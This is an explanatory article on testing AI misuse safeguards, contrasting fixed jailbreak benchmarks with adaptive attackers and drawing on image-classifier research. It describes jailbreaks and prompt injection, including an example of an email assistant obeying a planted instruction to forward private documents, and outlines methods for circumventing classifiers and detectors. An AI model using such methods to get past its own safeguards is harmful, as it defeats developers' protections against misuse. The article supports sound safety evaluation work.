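# Adaptive attackers versus fixed jailbreak sets in testing AI safeguards

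## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the two kinds of attacker

Companies that offer large language models to the public add technical safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some testers check these safeguards by running a fixed set of known attacks and counting how many succeed. Others study the particular defense and design attacks for it. The two methods can give very different results for the same defense. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads, had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark. The rate was 96% when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a search that adjusted its attacks to the model's responses.

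### What a safeguard consists of

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, defines a misuse safeguard as a technical intervention by a developer to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. System safeguards try to stop harmful output when someone who would misuse the model already has access to it. Access safeguards keep such people from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working as new attacks appear.

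Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a full set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer, which they expect to resemble what frontier companies use. Suppose a user asks the developer's assistant how to culture a dangerous pathogen. An input classifier, a separate model that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, checks the question first. It rejects harmful requests and logs the incident. If the classifier misses the question, it reaches the assistant, which the developer has trained to refuse such requests (refusal training). If the assistant answers anyway, an output classifier examines the question and answer together and can still block the reply.

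In addition to using these filters, the developer monitors accounts. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in bad enough cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks like those banks run on new customers make it harder to come back under another name. The developer also pays for reports of successful attacks, buys attacks on black markets if the price falls low enough, and retrains the assistant and the classifiers on all of these attacks every 24 hours.

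Researchers use "defense" more loosely, for any method of resisting attacks on a model, whether or not a company has deployed it. A published defense is often only one of the layers above, such as a training method or a single detector. An attack that breaks it won't necessarily break a system with several layers, but it does remove a reason to trust that layer.

### What a test tries to find out

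Clymer and colleagues aim to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to evade a model's safeguards. Specialists in the relevant danger write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, meaning people with a financial or other incentive to show that they can evade the safeguards, then tries to get the requests fulfilled. Graders score each reply from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). This gives each red-teamer a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled. The testers also count account bans as time. Instead of locking a red-teamer out, they tell him that he would have lost the account and add the time it would take to get another.

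The developer can then compare the curve with how long a real misuser would persist. These authors consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the model's help would save, the novice has little reason to bother.

A universal jailbreak, one reusable method that works across most harmful requests in a domain, would undermine this calculation. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as a procedure that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out and that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. Other studies use looser definitions. Finding such a method may take weeks, but reusing it for another request takes almost no effort, and the same is true for other users if the finder shares it.

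Nasr and colleagues instead ask whether a defense works at all against an attacker with plenty of computing power. They say explicitly that they aren't studying how hard each defense is to break. Both questions are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A company deciding on a release, for example, might accept a safeguard that can be evaded but takes a lot of effort to evade. Testing with a fixed set of old attacks doesn't answer either question very well. It can't measure the effort needed to break the current defense, because the attacks were developed against earlier models, and it gives no reason to think that the strongest attacker would use only those attacks.

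The US standards institute, NIST (2025), cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck than the testers could do, and that they describe a system only at the time of testing. Both limits apply to every kind of test.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a user help the model's safeguards should block. The user is the attacker, and the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in something the model will read. For example, an assistant that sorts a person's email might obey an instruction in a stranger's message to forward private documents. NIST points out that the victim of a prompt injection is often the primary user.

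People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about the security of language models, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. NIST's official terms do little to clear this up, because they also include "direct" prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user. In this account, "prompt injection" means what NIST calls "indirect" prompt injection.

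Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Nothing in the format reliably separates an instruction such as "summarize this message" from a command inside the message. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database treats text from a visitor as a command.

The evidence on prompt injection is relevant to misuse safeguards because the testing problem is the same. In both cases the attacker controls some of the model's input text and searches for wording that produces an output the defender wants to prevent. The same search methods work on both, and so do many defenses, such as training on known attacks or placing a detector in front of the model. Nasr and colleagues treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of one problem that adversarial machine learning researchers have studied for a decade.

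Still, lessons about how to test carry over from prompt injection to jailbreaks better than the percentages do. A jailbreaker can read each refusal and rephrase the request, but risks losing the account. Someone who hides text in a web page may never see how the victim's assistant responded to it, though he can practice on his own copy. Success also differs, because an assistant either sends an unauthorized email or doesn't, whereas it can give more or less help with a weapon. So a 96% success rate for prompt injection is a reason to distrust the fixed benchmark, but it isn't an estimate of how often jailbreaks succeed against a commercial chatbot.

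### Threat models, access and success rates

Any claim that a defense is robust needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of defenses for image classifiers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list what a threat model might reveal to the attacker or withhold: the model's architecture and weights, its training algorithm and training data, any random numbers the defense generates while running, and whether the attacker can send queries and what comes back. They argue that a credible threat model gives the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because they don't consider a defense that takes ten seconds to break more robust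 than one that takes one second.

Researchers usually compress all this into three levels of access.

- **White-box:** the attacker has full access to the model's internals, including the weights. This allows him to compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would move the model toward the output he wants.
- **Gray-box:** the attacker has partial information, such as design documents or a numerical score attached to each output.
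- **Black-box:** the attacker can send inputs and see the visible outputs, and that is all.

Papers use these labels differently. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, call an attacker black-box even if the attacker sees the scores the model assigns to each possible next word. That attacker has a large advantage over one who sees only the text, because the scores can show that a failed attempt came close. Checking what the attacker could see is safer than relying on the label.

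The usual result of a test is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack targets on which the attack achieves its goal within a stated number of attempts. A target might be one harmful question from a list, or one unauthorized action by an assistant. When a test uses several attacks, the ASR depends on how their results are combined. If two attacks each work on a different half of the targets, each has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every target. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each target by the best attack against it, which gives an ASR of 100% in this example.

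### The order of moves

A static attack set is a collection of attacks that testers choose before they test the defense and don't change in response to it. An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts attacks after learning about the defense. Under the standard definition, from Athalye and colleagues, an adaptive attacker constructs the attack after the defense "has been completely specified", uses knowledge of the defense, and is restricted only by the threat model.

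An attack is therefore adaptive only relative to a particular defense. The attack that broke version one of a filter becomes part of a static set as soon as the developer releases version two. An attacker can also adapt without white-box access, by learning from the model's replies. NIST places adaptive attacks under white-box knowledge, but later work on language models also counts attacks that rely only on replies as adaptive.

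The difference is easier to see in symbols. Write $s(a, D)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against defense $D$. A static test reports the worst result, from the defender's point of view, over a set $A_0$ that existed before $D$ did:

$$R_{\text{static}}(D) = \max_{a \in A_0} s(a, D)$$

An adaptive test reports the worst result over attacks that somebody chose with $D$ in view:

$$R_{\text{adaptive}}(D) = \max_{a \in A(D)} s(a, D)$$

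The second formula differs from the first only in replacing $A_0$, a fixed set of attacks, with $A(D)$, a set that depends on the defense. When the developer changes the defense, the set of attacks changes too.

A defense that refuses only inputs exactly matching one of the thousand texts in $A_0$ would get a perfect static score of 0%, but it would be no better than no defense against an attacker who changes a word. No serious developer would ship it, but training a model or a detector on known attacks can produce a less extreme version of the same flaw, and the developer can't tell from the static score how much less extreme it is.

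The problem arises even if the developer has never looked at $A_0$, because the people who wrote those attacks were trying to get past older models and had no reason to work around a filter that didn't exist yet. In most of machine learning, old cases are a decent guide to new ones, since new photographs of cats look much like old ones. But an attacker chooses inputs because the defense handles them badly, so real attacks will fall outside the distribution of any fixed set, as Nasr and colleagues argue.

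An adaptive test, like a static one, gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Let $T$ be the set of every attack that the threat model permits. The true worst case is the maximum of $s(a, D)$ over $T$, but nobody can try every attack in $T$, and $A_0$ and $A(D)$ are both small parts of it. An adaptive tester who makes little effort could even get a lower score than the static set gives, which is a good reason to include the old attacks in $A(D)$. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A high score under either kind of test is therefore strong evidence of weakness, but how much a low score shows depends on how hard the testers tried to raise it.

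### Kerckhoffs's principle

How much should the attacker know about $D$? Cryptographers answered this question for ciphers long before language models existed. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for designing military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect, and enemies could easily capture codebooks in the field. His second rule was that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Only the key, a short secret that users can memorize and change, has to stay hidden. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

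Nasr and colleagues apply the assumption that the attacker knows the defense's design to language models, so that their results reflect the strength of the defense rather than the ignorance of the attacker. The assumption doesn't fit perfectly, because most AI safeguards have nothing that corresponds to a key. The closest equivalent in the 2018 study was randomness. When a defense used random numbers, the attacker knew everything about it except which numbers it would draw. Refusal training has no such component, so if knowing how the developer trained the model is enough to get past it, the developer can't issue a new key and has to retrain the model.

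A test that hands over the design will overstate what the average user of a commercial service could do alone, since that user sees only the service's replies and surely doesn't know how the classifiers work. NIST calls black-box attacks, which don't require such knowledge, the most practical ones. But people can learn a good deal about a design by probing it, and successful attacks spread. Clymer and colleagues have their red team search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, on the grounds that ordinary users would do the same. Their novice doesn't need to understand the classifiers if he can buy a universal jailbreak from someone who does.

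## How fixed jailbreak sets are built and what their scores mean

To run a static test, testers collect harmful requests that a model should refuse and disguise each one with known attack techniques. They send the disguised requests to the model, have a judge label the answers, and report how many attacks worked. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers that publishes standard AI tests, follows this procedure closely. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the benchmark in detail.

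### A static test from start to finish

Goel and colleagues begin with 1,200 requests, or "seed prompts", from a public set that MLCommons wrote for an earlier safety test. The seeds cover twelve kinds of harm, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and defamation. Some imitate a naive user, and others a user who knows the subject. The testers first send every seed to the model unaltered, because a model may answer some harmful requests without any attack.

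A program then rewrites every seed with every attack technique. Some techniques are templates, which place the request inside a prepared text such as a fictional scene. Others are encodings, which put the request in another form, such as a cipher or a less common language. Version 0.5 leaves out computer-optimized attacks, and each attack is a single message.

A language model acts as the judge. It reads the original request along with the answer and labels the answer violating or non-violating, though in a small check it passed about 17% of violating answers as safe and flagged about 30% of safe ones. The safe rate is the share of non-violating answers, and the main result is the difference between two safe rates:

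$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without attacks} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

Across the 39 text models in the test, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% on plain requests to 60.07% on attack prompts, a drop of about 20 percentage points. The models gave violating answers to about 40% of the attack prompts, but also to about 20% of the plain requests. Reporting only the 40% would credit the attacks with many violating answers that the models would have given anyway.

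MLCommons also converts the rates into five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing each model with a reference model. No model got a grade above Good under attack, and 35 of the 39 did worse than they had without attacks. On the results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the Good band runs from 7.7% to 23.1% violating answers, so a model could fail on more than a fifth of the attack prompts and still get a Good.

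Version 0.5, from October 2025, covers only open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), which MLCommons doesn't name. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. In February 2026 it instead released version 0.7, which has no new scores. MLCommons (2026) introduced the document with the words "This is not a Benchmark release". In that document, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) propose a classification of attack techniques and a method for future tests. They say that the current evaluation protocol can't support strong claims about robustness, partly because nobody has measured how the judge's reliability varies across kinds of attack. In June 2026 MLCommons' website still showed the results of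 version 0.5.

### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and FORTRESS

Before 2024, many datasets mixed prompts from different sources and measured success in ad hoc ways, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). *HarmBench* (2024) provided a common list of harmful requests and a common judge, a language model trained to label answers as people would. It also reported results for 18 attack methods against 33 models. Two months later, *JailbreakBench* (2024) added an archive of attack texts so that other researchers could rerun the same attacks. According to Goel and colleagues, the archive includes texts from an adaptive attack. Once archived, those texts are fixed and do not adapt to later models.

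Neither JailbreakBench nor HarmBench requires testers to use a fixed set of attacks. JailbreakBench accepts adaptive attacks, and Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench when they attacked jailbreak defenses adaptively. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people tried to get models to comply with 240 HarmBench requests over several turns of conversation. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that automated single-turn attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. Fixing the list of requests makes results easier to compare, and it isn't a problem unless the attacks are fixed too.

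FORTRESS is a benchmark from the data and evaluation company Scale AI. Experienced red-teamers wrote each of its adversarial prompts as a single text, so the request can't be separated from its disguise. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Fortress*, reports 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities.

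Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains information someone could use to do harm. Three language models answer each question, and the majority decides. The share of "yes" results is the harm score for that prompt, and the average over all prompts is the model's risk score, from 0 to 100. This differs from an attack success rate, because a risk score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the responses got a "yes" on every question and the rest got none, or that every response got a "yes" on a fifth of its questions.

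FORTRESS also pairs each public adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. This matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect risk score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 13 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.5% of them, but its risk score was 74.

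Scale AI still updates the leaderboard, which now includes 2026 models such as Muse Spark, which has a risk score of about 20. It is unclear which prompts produce the scores, because the September 2025 version of Scale AI's page attributes them to the public prompts alone in one place and to the public and private prompts together in another.

### Averages hide the strongest attack

Goel and colleagues give every technique equal weight and point out that weak techniques therefore dampen the effect of strong ones. Suppose one technique in a set of ten always works and the other nine never do. The average success rate is 10%. Adding ten more useless techniques lowers it to 5%, but the model is no safer, because an attacker who knows which technique works will still succeed every time.

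The real results are less extreme but still vary a lot. In the text test, the two most effective techniques had a large effect on the overall score, and the least effective had almost none. MLCommons also tested five models that accept images, using just two techniques. One technique succeeded every time against one model and never against another. Goel and colleagues conclude that the results depend critically on which techniques the testers choose. They also say that their grades don't assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

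### How a defense can score well without being robust

The most direct way for a defense to score well on a fixed jailbreak set is for its developers to train or tune it on the attacks in the set, or on close variants of them. Nasr and colleagues describe a defense called RPO, which adds to the model's prompt a passage optimized partly on previously generated attacks. Three of the detectors they studied are classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Holding back some examples for the test, the usual remedy in machine learning, only shows whether the defense can handle more attacks from the same collection.

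The age of a fixed set is another problem, because developers of newer models have had time to study the old attacks. Scale AI's red-teamers wrote the FORTRESS prompts against leading models of 2025 or earlier, and the same prompts are now used to rank models from 2026. If the newer models do better, the score doesn't show whether their safeguards improved in general or their developers trained on the 500 public prompts.

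The sets are also less varied than their size suggests, since thousands of prompts may come from a handful of techniques. Goel and colleagues list eight other text jailbreak benchmarks, and none of the ones whose techniques they count has more than 19. Maple and colleagues note that widely publicized styles such as role-play tend to dominate informal collections, leaving less visible techniques underrepresented. A developer could greatly improve a model's score on such a collection by defending against role-play alone.

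When a score has consequences, people work to improve it. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap for each kind of harm before release. This is a sensible use of the benchmark, but a company that exceeds the limit has a reason to defend against the techniques in the test first, and perhaps only those.

Secrecy helps somewhat. MLCommons doesn't publish its attacks or even the papers they came from, though it describes them privately to the owners of the systems it tests. Scale AI keeps about half of its prompts private. But outsiders can't check how old or how varied secret attacks are. A benchmark's owner can also retire a set, as Scale AI did in January 2025 with the 1,000 human-written prompts in its *Adversarial Robustness* benchmark. However, changing the attacks breaks the comparison with earlier results. Maple and colleagues warn that it then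 becomes difficult to tell whether a system is more robust or the attacks are just different.

### Zero successes in 300 trials

A perfect score on a static test still leaves some statistical uncertainty. Suppose testers draw 300 attacks at random from some source and none of them works. Let $p$ be the share of attacks in that source that would work. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

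$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

This is about 1%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a success. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The result gives limited assurance even against attacks from the same source. If $p$ were 1%, another 300 of those attacks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one success. A developer whose model receives millions of messages can't treat a 1% success rate as negligible.

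The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 attacks come from applying 10 templates to 30 requests. A model that detects a template may refuse all 30 requests that use it. If the template alone decides the outcome, the testers have only 10 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of templates that work is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. Actual tests fall somewhere between these extremes, and readers can't tell where from the total number of prompts.

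The assumption that prompts are drawn at random is harder to defend. Testers choose attacks because they are famous, easy to run, or worked before, so there is often no well-defined population of attacks to which the 1% could apply. Maple and colleagues want to assign every prompt to exactly one category of technique, so that testers could sample the categories evenly. That would give the figure a clearer meaning, but it would still cover only techniques that somebody had already documented and listed.

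Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past a safeguard. A random sample of 300 will miss such wordings 99.7% of the time, and the testers will then report a success rate of zero. An attacker who can tell that one wording came closer than another can keep the better one, change it slightly and try again, and might reach a working attack within a few hundred attempts. The rule of three limits how common successful attacks are in the source, not how easily someone can find one. A larger fixed set would lower that limit without making the attacker's search any harder. With 30,000 trials and no successes, the limit would be 0.01%, still ten times the true rate in this example.

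### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

Static sets are still useful, partly because they are cheap to run. JailbreakBench's developers designed their test to run entirely on cloud-based models, so a small research group doesn't need its own specialized hardware. Other people can also repeat the test with the same prompts, which is difficult with a human attacker, whose performance varies from day to day.

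Static sets also make comparisons easier. Nasr and colleagues caution that their adaptive results aren't necessarily comparable across defenses, because they tested each defense using the procedure from its original paper. MLCommons uses the same seeds, techniques and judge for every text model, so differences in the results come mostly from the models. The ranking applies only to those attacks, and another technique could reverse it.

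Fixed jailbreak sets may be most useful for comparing a model with its own previous version. Developers change models often, and a change that makes an assistant more helpful can also make it vulnerable again to old attacks. If they rerun the same prompts after each update, they will notice when an attack that used to fail starts working. The age of the attacks matters little here, because the developers are checking whether the model has lost protection it already had. Sorting the results by technique, as Maple and colleagues recommend, also helps them see what to repair.

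When a model fails a static test and someone has confirmed that its answer is harmful, the testers have found an attack that works, whether or not their set of attacks is representative. If the attack came from a public source, other people can copy it without knowing why it works. Passing shows only that these particular attacks, in these forms, didn't work when the testers tried them. FAR.AI (2026) makes the same distinction in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* about its own test, which recombines publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI says a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure, but one that fails can be broken with public methods.

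Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A defense that passes a static set therefore still needs an adaptive test. It makes sense to run the static set first because it takes little effort, and a defense that fails it needs repair before adaptive testing.

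## What image-classifier research learned about adaptive attacks

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly broke defenses for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a class such as "cat" or "truck". Most of these defenses had passed their developers' own tests. The researchers studied each defense and then designed an attack for it. They also published what had gone wrong in the original tests, which is useful to anyone testing safeguards on language models. Images are an easier case than text because an attacker can change a pixel by a small amount, which isn't possible with a word.

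### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a model classifies wrongly. Given an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier puts in a class other than $y$. One common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers often set $\epsilon$ at 8 of these units (written 8/255), too small a change for people to notice.

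The most popular attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe it as an update that the attacker repeats many times. For the distance above, the update is:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, and $B$ is the set of all images within $\epsilon$ of the original. The attack starts at a random point in $B$. The loss $L(x_i, y)$ rises as the classifier moves away from the correct answer $y$. Its gradient, $\nabla_{x_i} L$, shows for each pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and "sign" keeps only that direction. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. $\text{Proj}_B$ pulls any value more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to that limit.

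Suppose a pixel has the value 100, $\epsilon$ is 8 and $\alpha$ is 2. If raising the value keeps increasing the loss, an attack that starts from the original image raises it to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, and the projection keeps it from going higher. PGD does this for every pixel value at once.

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still gets right under attack. A low figure means the attack was strong.

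### Fooling a classifier and a detector with one loss

Instead of trying to classify adversarial examples correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them, much as an input classifier rejects harmful requests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the developers trained it but can't access the trained version.

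Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two older, simpler attacks. When Carlini and Wagner switched to a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of normal images.

Another detector worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because of the pixels at the edge of each image. These are almost always zero, and the usual attacks made them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, this difference between normal and adversarial images disappeared. The detector relied on a side effect of existing attacks rather than a general property of adversarial examples, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the edges unchanged. A filter trained on known jailbreaks could have the same weakness.

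An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the loss. Let $Z_i(x')$ be the score that the classifier gives to class $i$, and let $D(x')$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects the image. The attacker wants the classifier to choose a target class $t$. A simplified version of a loss that Carlini and Wagner used is:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \big(\ell_{\text{class}}(x') + \ell_{\text{det}}(x')\big)$$

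$$\ell_{\text{class}}(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{det}}(x') = \max\big(D(x'),\ 0\big)$$

The first term keeps the change to the image small, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the other two. $\ell_{\text{class}}$ reaches zero when no class scores higher than the target, and $\ell_{\text{det}}$ reaches zero when the detector no longer rejects the image.

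Suppose the picture shows a cat and the target is "dog". At the start, the cat score is 7, the dog score is 4 and the detector's score is −1, so the two losses are 3 and 0. An ordinary attack might raise the dog score to 8 and lower the cat score to 5, but also raise the detector's score to 2. An attacker who uses only $\ell_{\text{class}}$ would stop there, since that loss is now zero, and the detector would reject the image. The combined loss still includes a penalty of 2, so the search continues until it finds an image that gets past both models.

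Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors with losses designed this way. One detector, a separate neural network, had caught 98% of adversarial examples when the attacker ignored it. The new attack succeeded every time, and the average distortion on MNIST rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Keeping the trained detector secret helped little. When an attacker trained a substitute on different data and made adversarial examples for it, 98% of them also worked on the real detector, though they needed more distortion.

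The choice of loss mattered a great deal. One detector ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off (dropout) and rejected images on which the runs disagreed. Carlini and Wagner first tried a combined function like those that had worked on earlier detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The disagreement score varied over several orders of magnitude, so no value of $c$ balanced it against the rest of the loss. They then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for an image that would fool all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector mostly withstood an adaptive attack.

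"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" describes dropout as the only defense it tested that was not completely broken. Attackers had to distort CIFAR-10 images about five times as much to get past it, but people still couldn't see the changes.

### Defenses that broke the gradient

PGD works only if the gradient points in a useful direction. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were presented as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples still existed, but standard attacks couldn't find them because the defenses had removed the gradient or made it wrong or random.

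A defense might, for example, round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A neural network computes its output in a forward pass from input to output, and a backward pass then computes the gradient. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone but substitutes a smooth function for the troublesome step on the backward pass. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is the rounding step, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so the attacker can treat $g$ as if it did nothing:

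$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker rounds the current image $\hat{x}$, takes the gradient of the bare classifier at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to update $\hat{x}$. The gradient points in roughly the right direction but is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps.

One of the defenses, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers wrote a special attack for this format and reported 80% accuracy under it when they combined the encoding with adversarial training (training the model on attacks). But adversarial examples made for a different model lowered the accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack that does worse than examples made for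 another model isn't working properly. Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy to 30%, and to 0% for the encoding without adversarial training.

There are other signs of the same problem. An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture, so a success rate below 100% points to a faulty attack. The attack is also suspect if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or if a single large step works better than many small ones.

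Other defenses added randomness. One resized each image by a random amount and put random padding around it. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Let $f(x, r)$ be the classifier's output for image $x$ under random choice $r$, and let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be independent draws. The gradient of the expected output is then roughly the average of the gradients for the separate draws:

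$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(x, r)\big] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_n)}{n}$$

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the resizing defense, dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack tested in that paper left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce that to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. They needed to know only the range of numbers the defense could draw from, not which ones it would draw.

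The team completely circumvented six of the seven defenses and got past the seventh 45% of the time. The other two defenses relied on adversarial training, and the team couldn't push their accuracy below the originally claimed level.

### Thirteen more defenses

In 2017 almost no researchers tested their defenses against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about a third did so in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and circumvented all of them. The team needed no new techniques, so it concluded that the problem was how researchers ran their tests. The researchers behind twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

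The table gives six of the results on CIFAR-10. The limit on changes was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

| Defense | Robust accuracy in the original test | Robust accuracy in the new test | What the new attack did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over many nearby images |
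| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removed steps that made gradients unstable |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | Took more and larger steps, then added a different attack |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Included the random mixing in every step |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% | Averaged over the randomness in every step |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Used a loss that tracked success |

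Some defenses stayed above zero accuracy under attack, but the results still undermine the original claims because an attacker gained so much from changes the first testers could have made themselves.

Above all, Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping the attack simple. One detector accepted an image only if random noise didn't change its classification much and an attack could change the classification within a certain number of steps. The detector's original evaluation had used a four-term loss to try to beat both checks. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make an image that the classifier confidently misclassified, then searched along the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed both checks. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images. It is also easier to find out why an attack failed when the attack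 is simple.

An adaptive attack should target every part of the defense. One defense compressed each image before classifying it, but its original evaluation used only adversarial examples made for a classifier without the compression. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step in their attack, they could fool the classifier by changing a median of 14.8 pixels per image, about the same as for an undefended model.

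An attacker may be able to break a complicated defense by targeting only the part that most affects its output. One defense used three neural networks and calculated each class's score from four terms. Three of the terms hardly differed between classes, so attacking only the fourth reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

The loss also has to track success, so that improving it always brings the attacker closer to the goal. Asymmetrical adversarial training used a separate detector for each class, and one version classified each input as the class whose detector gave the highest score. The original attack was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But it could do this by raising every detector's score equally, including the correct one's, which wouldn't change the chosen class. The new attack raised the score of one wrong class relative to the highest of the others.

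Finally, testers should try several ways of optimizing the loss and let each run long enough. The diverse ensemble was originally tested with several attacks, but three of them were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, running for 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack from different starting points reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

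### Reusing an adaptive attack

Many of the researchers whose defenses failed in 2020 had tested them with an attack that broke an earlier defense. For the new defense, such an attack belongs to the static set $A_0$, and the researchers may well have designed the defense with it in mind.

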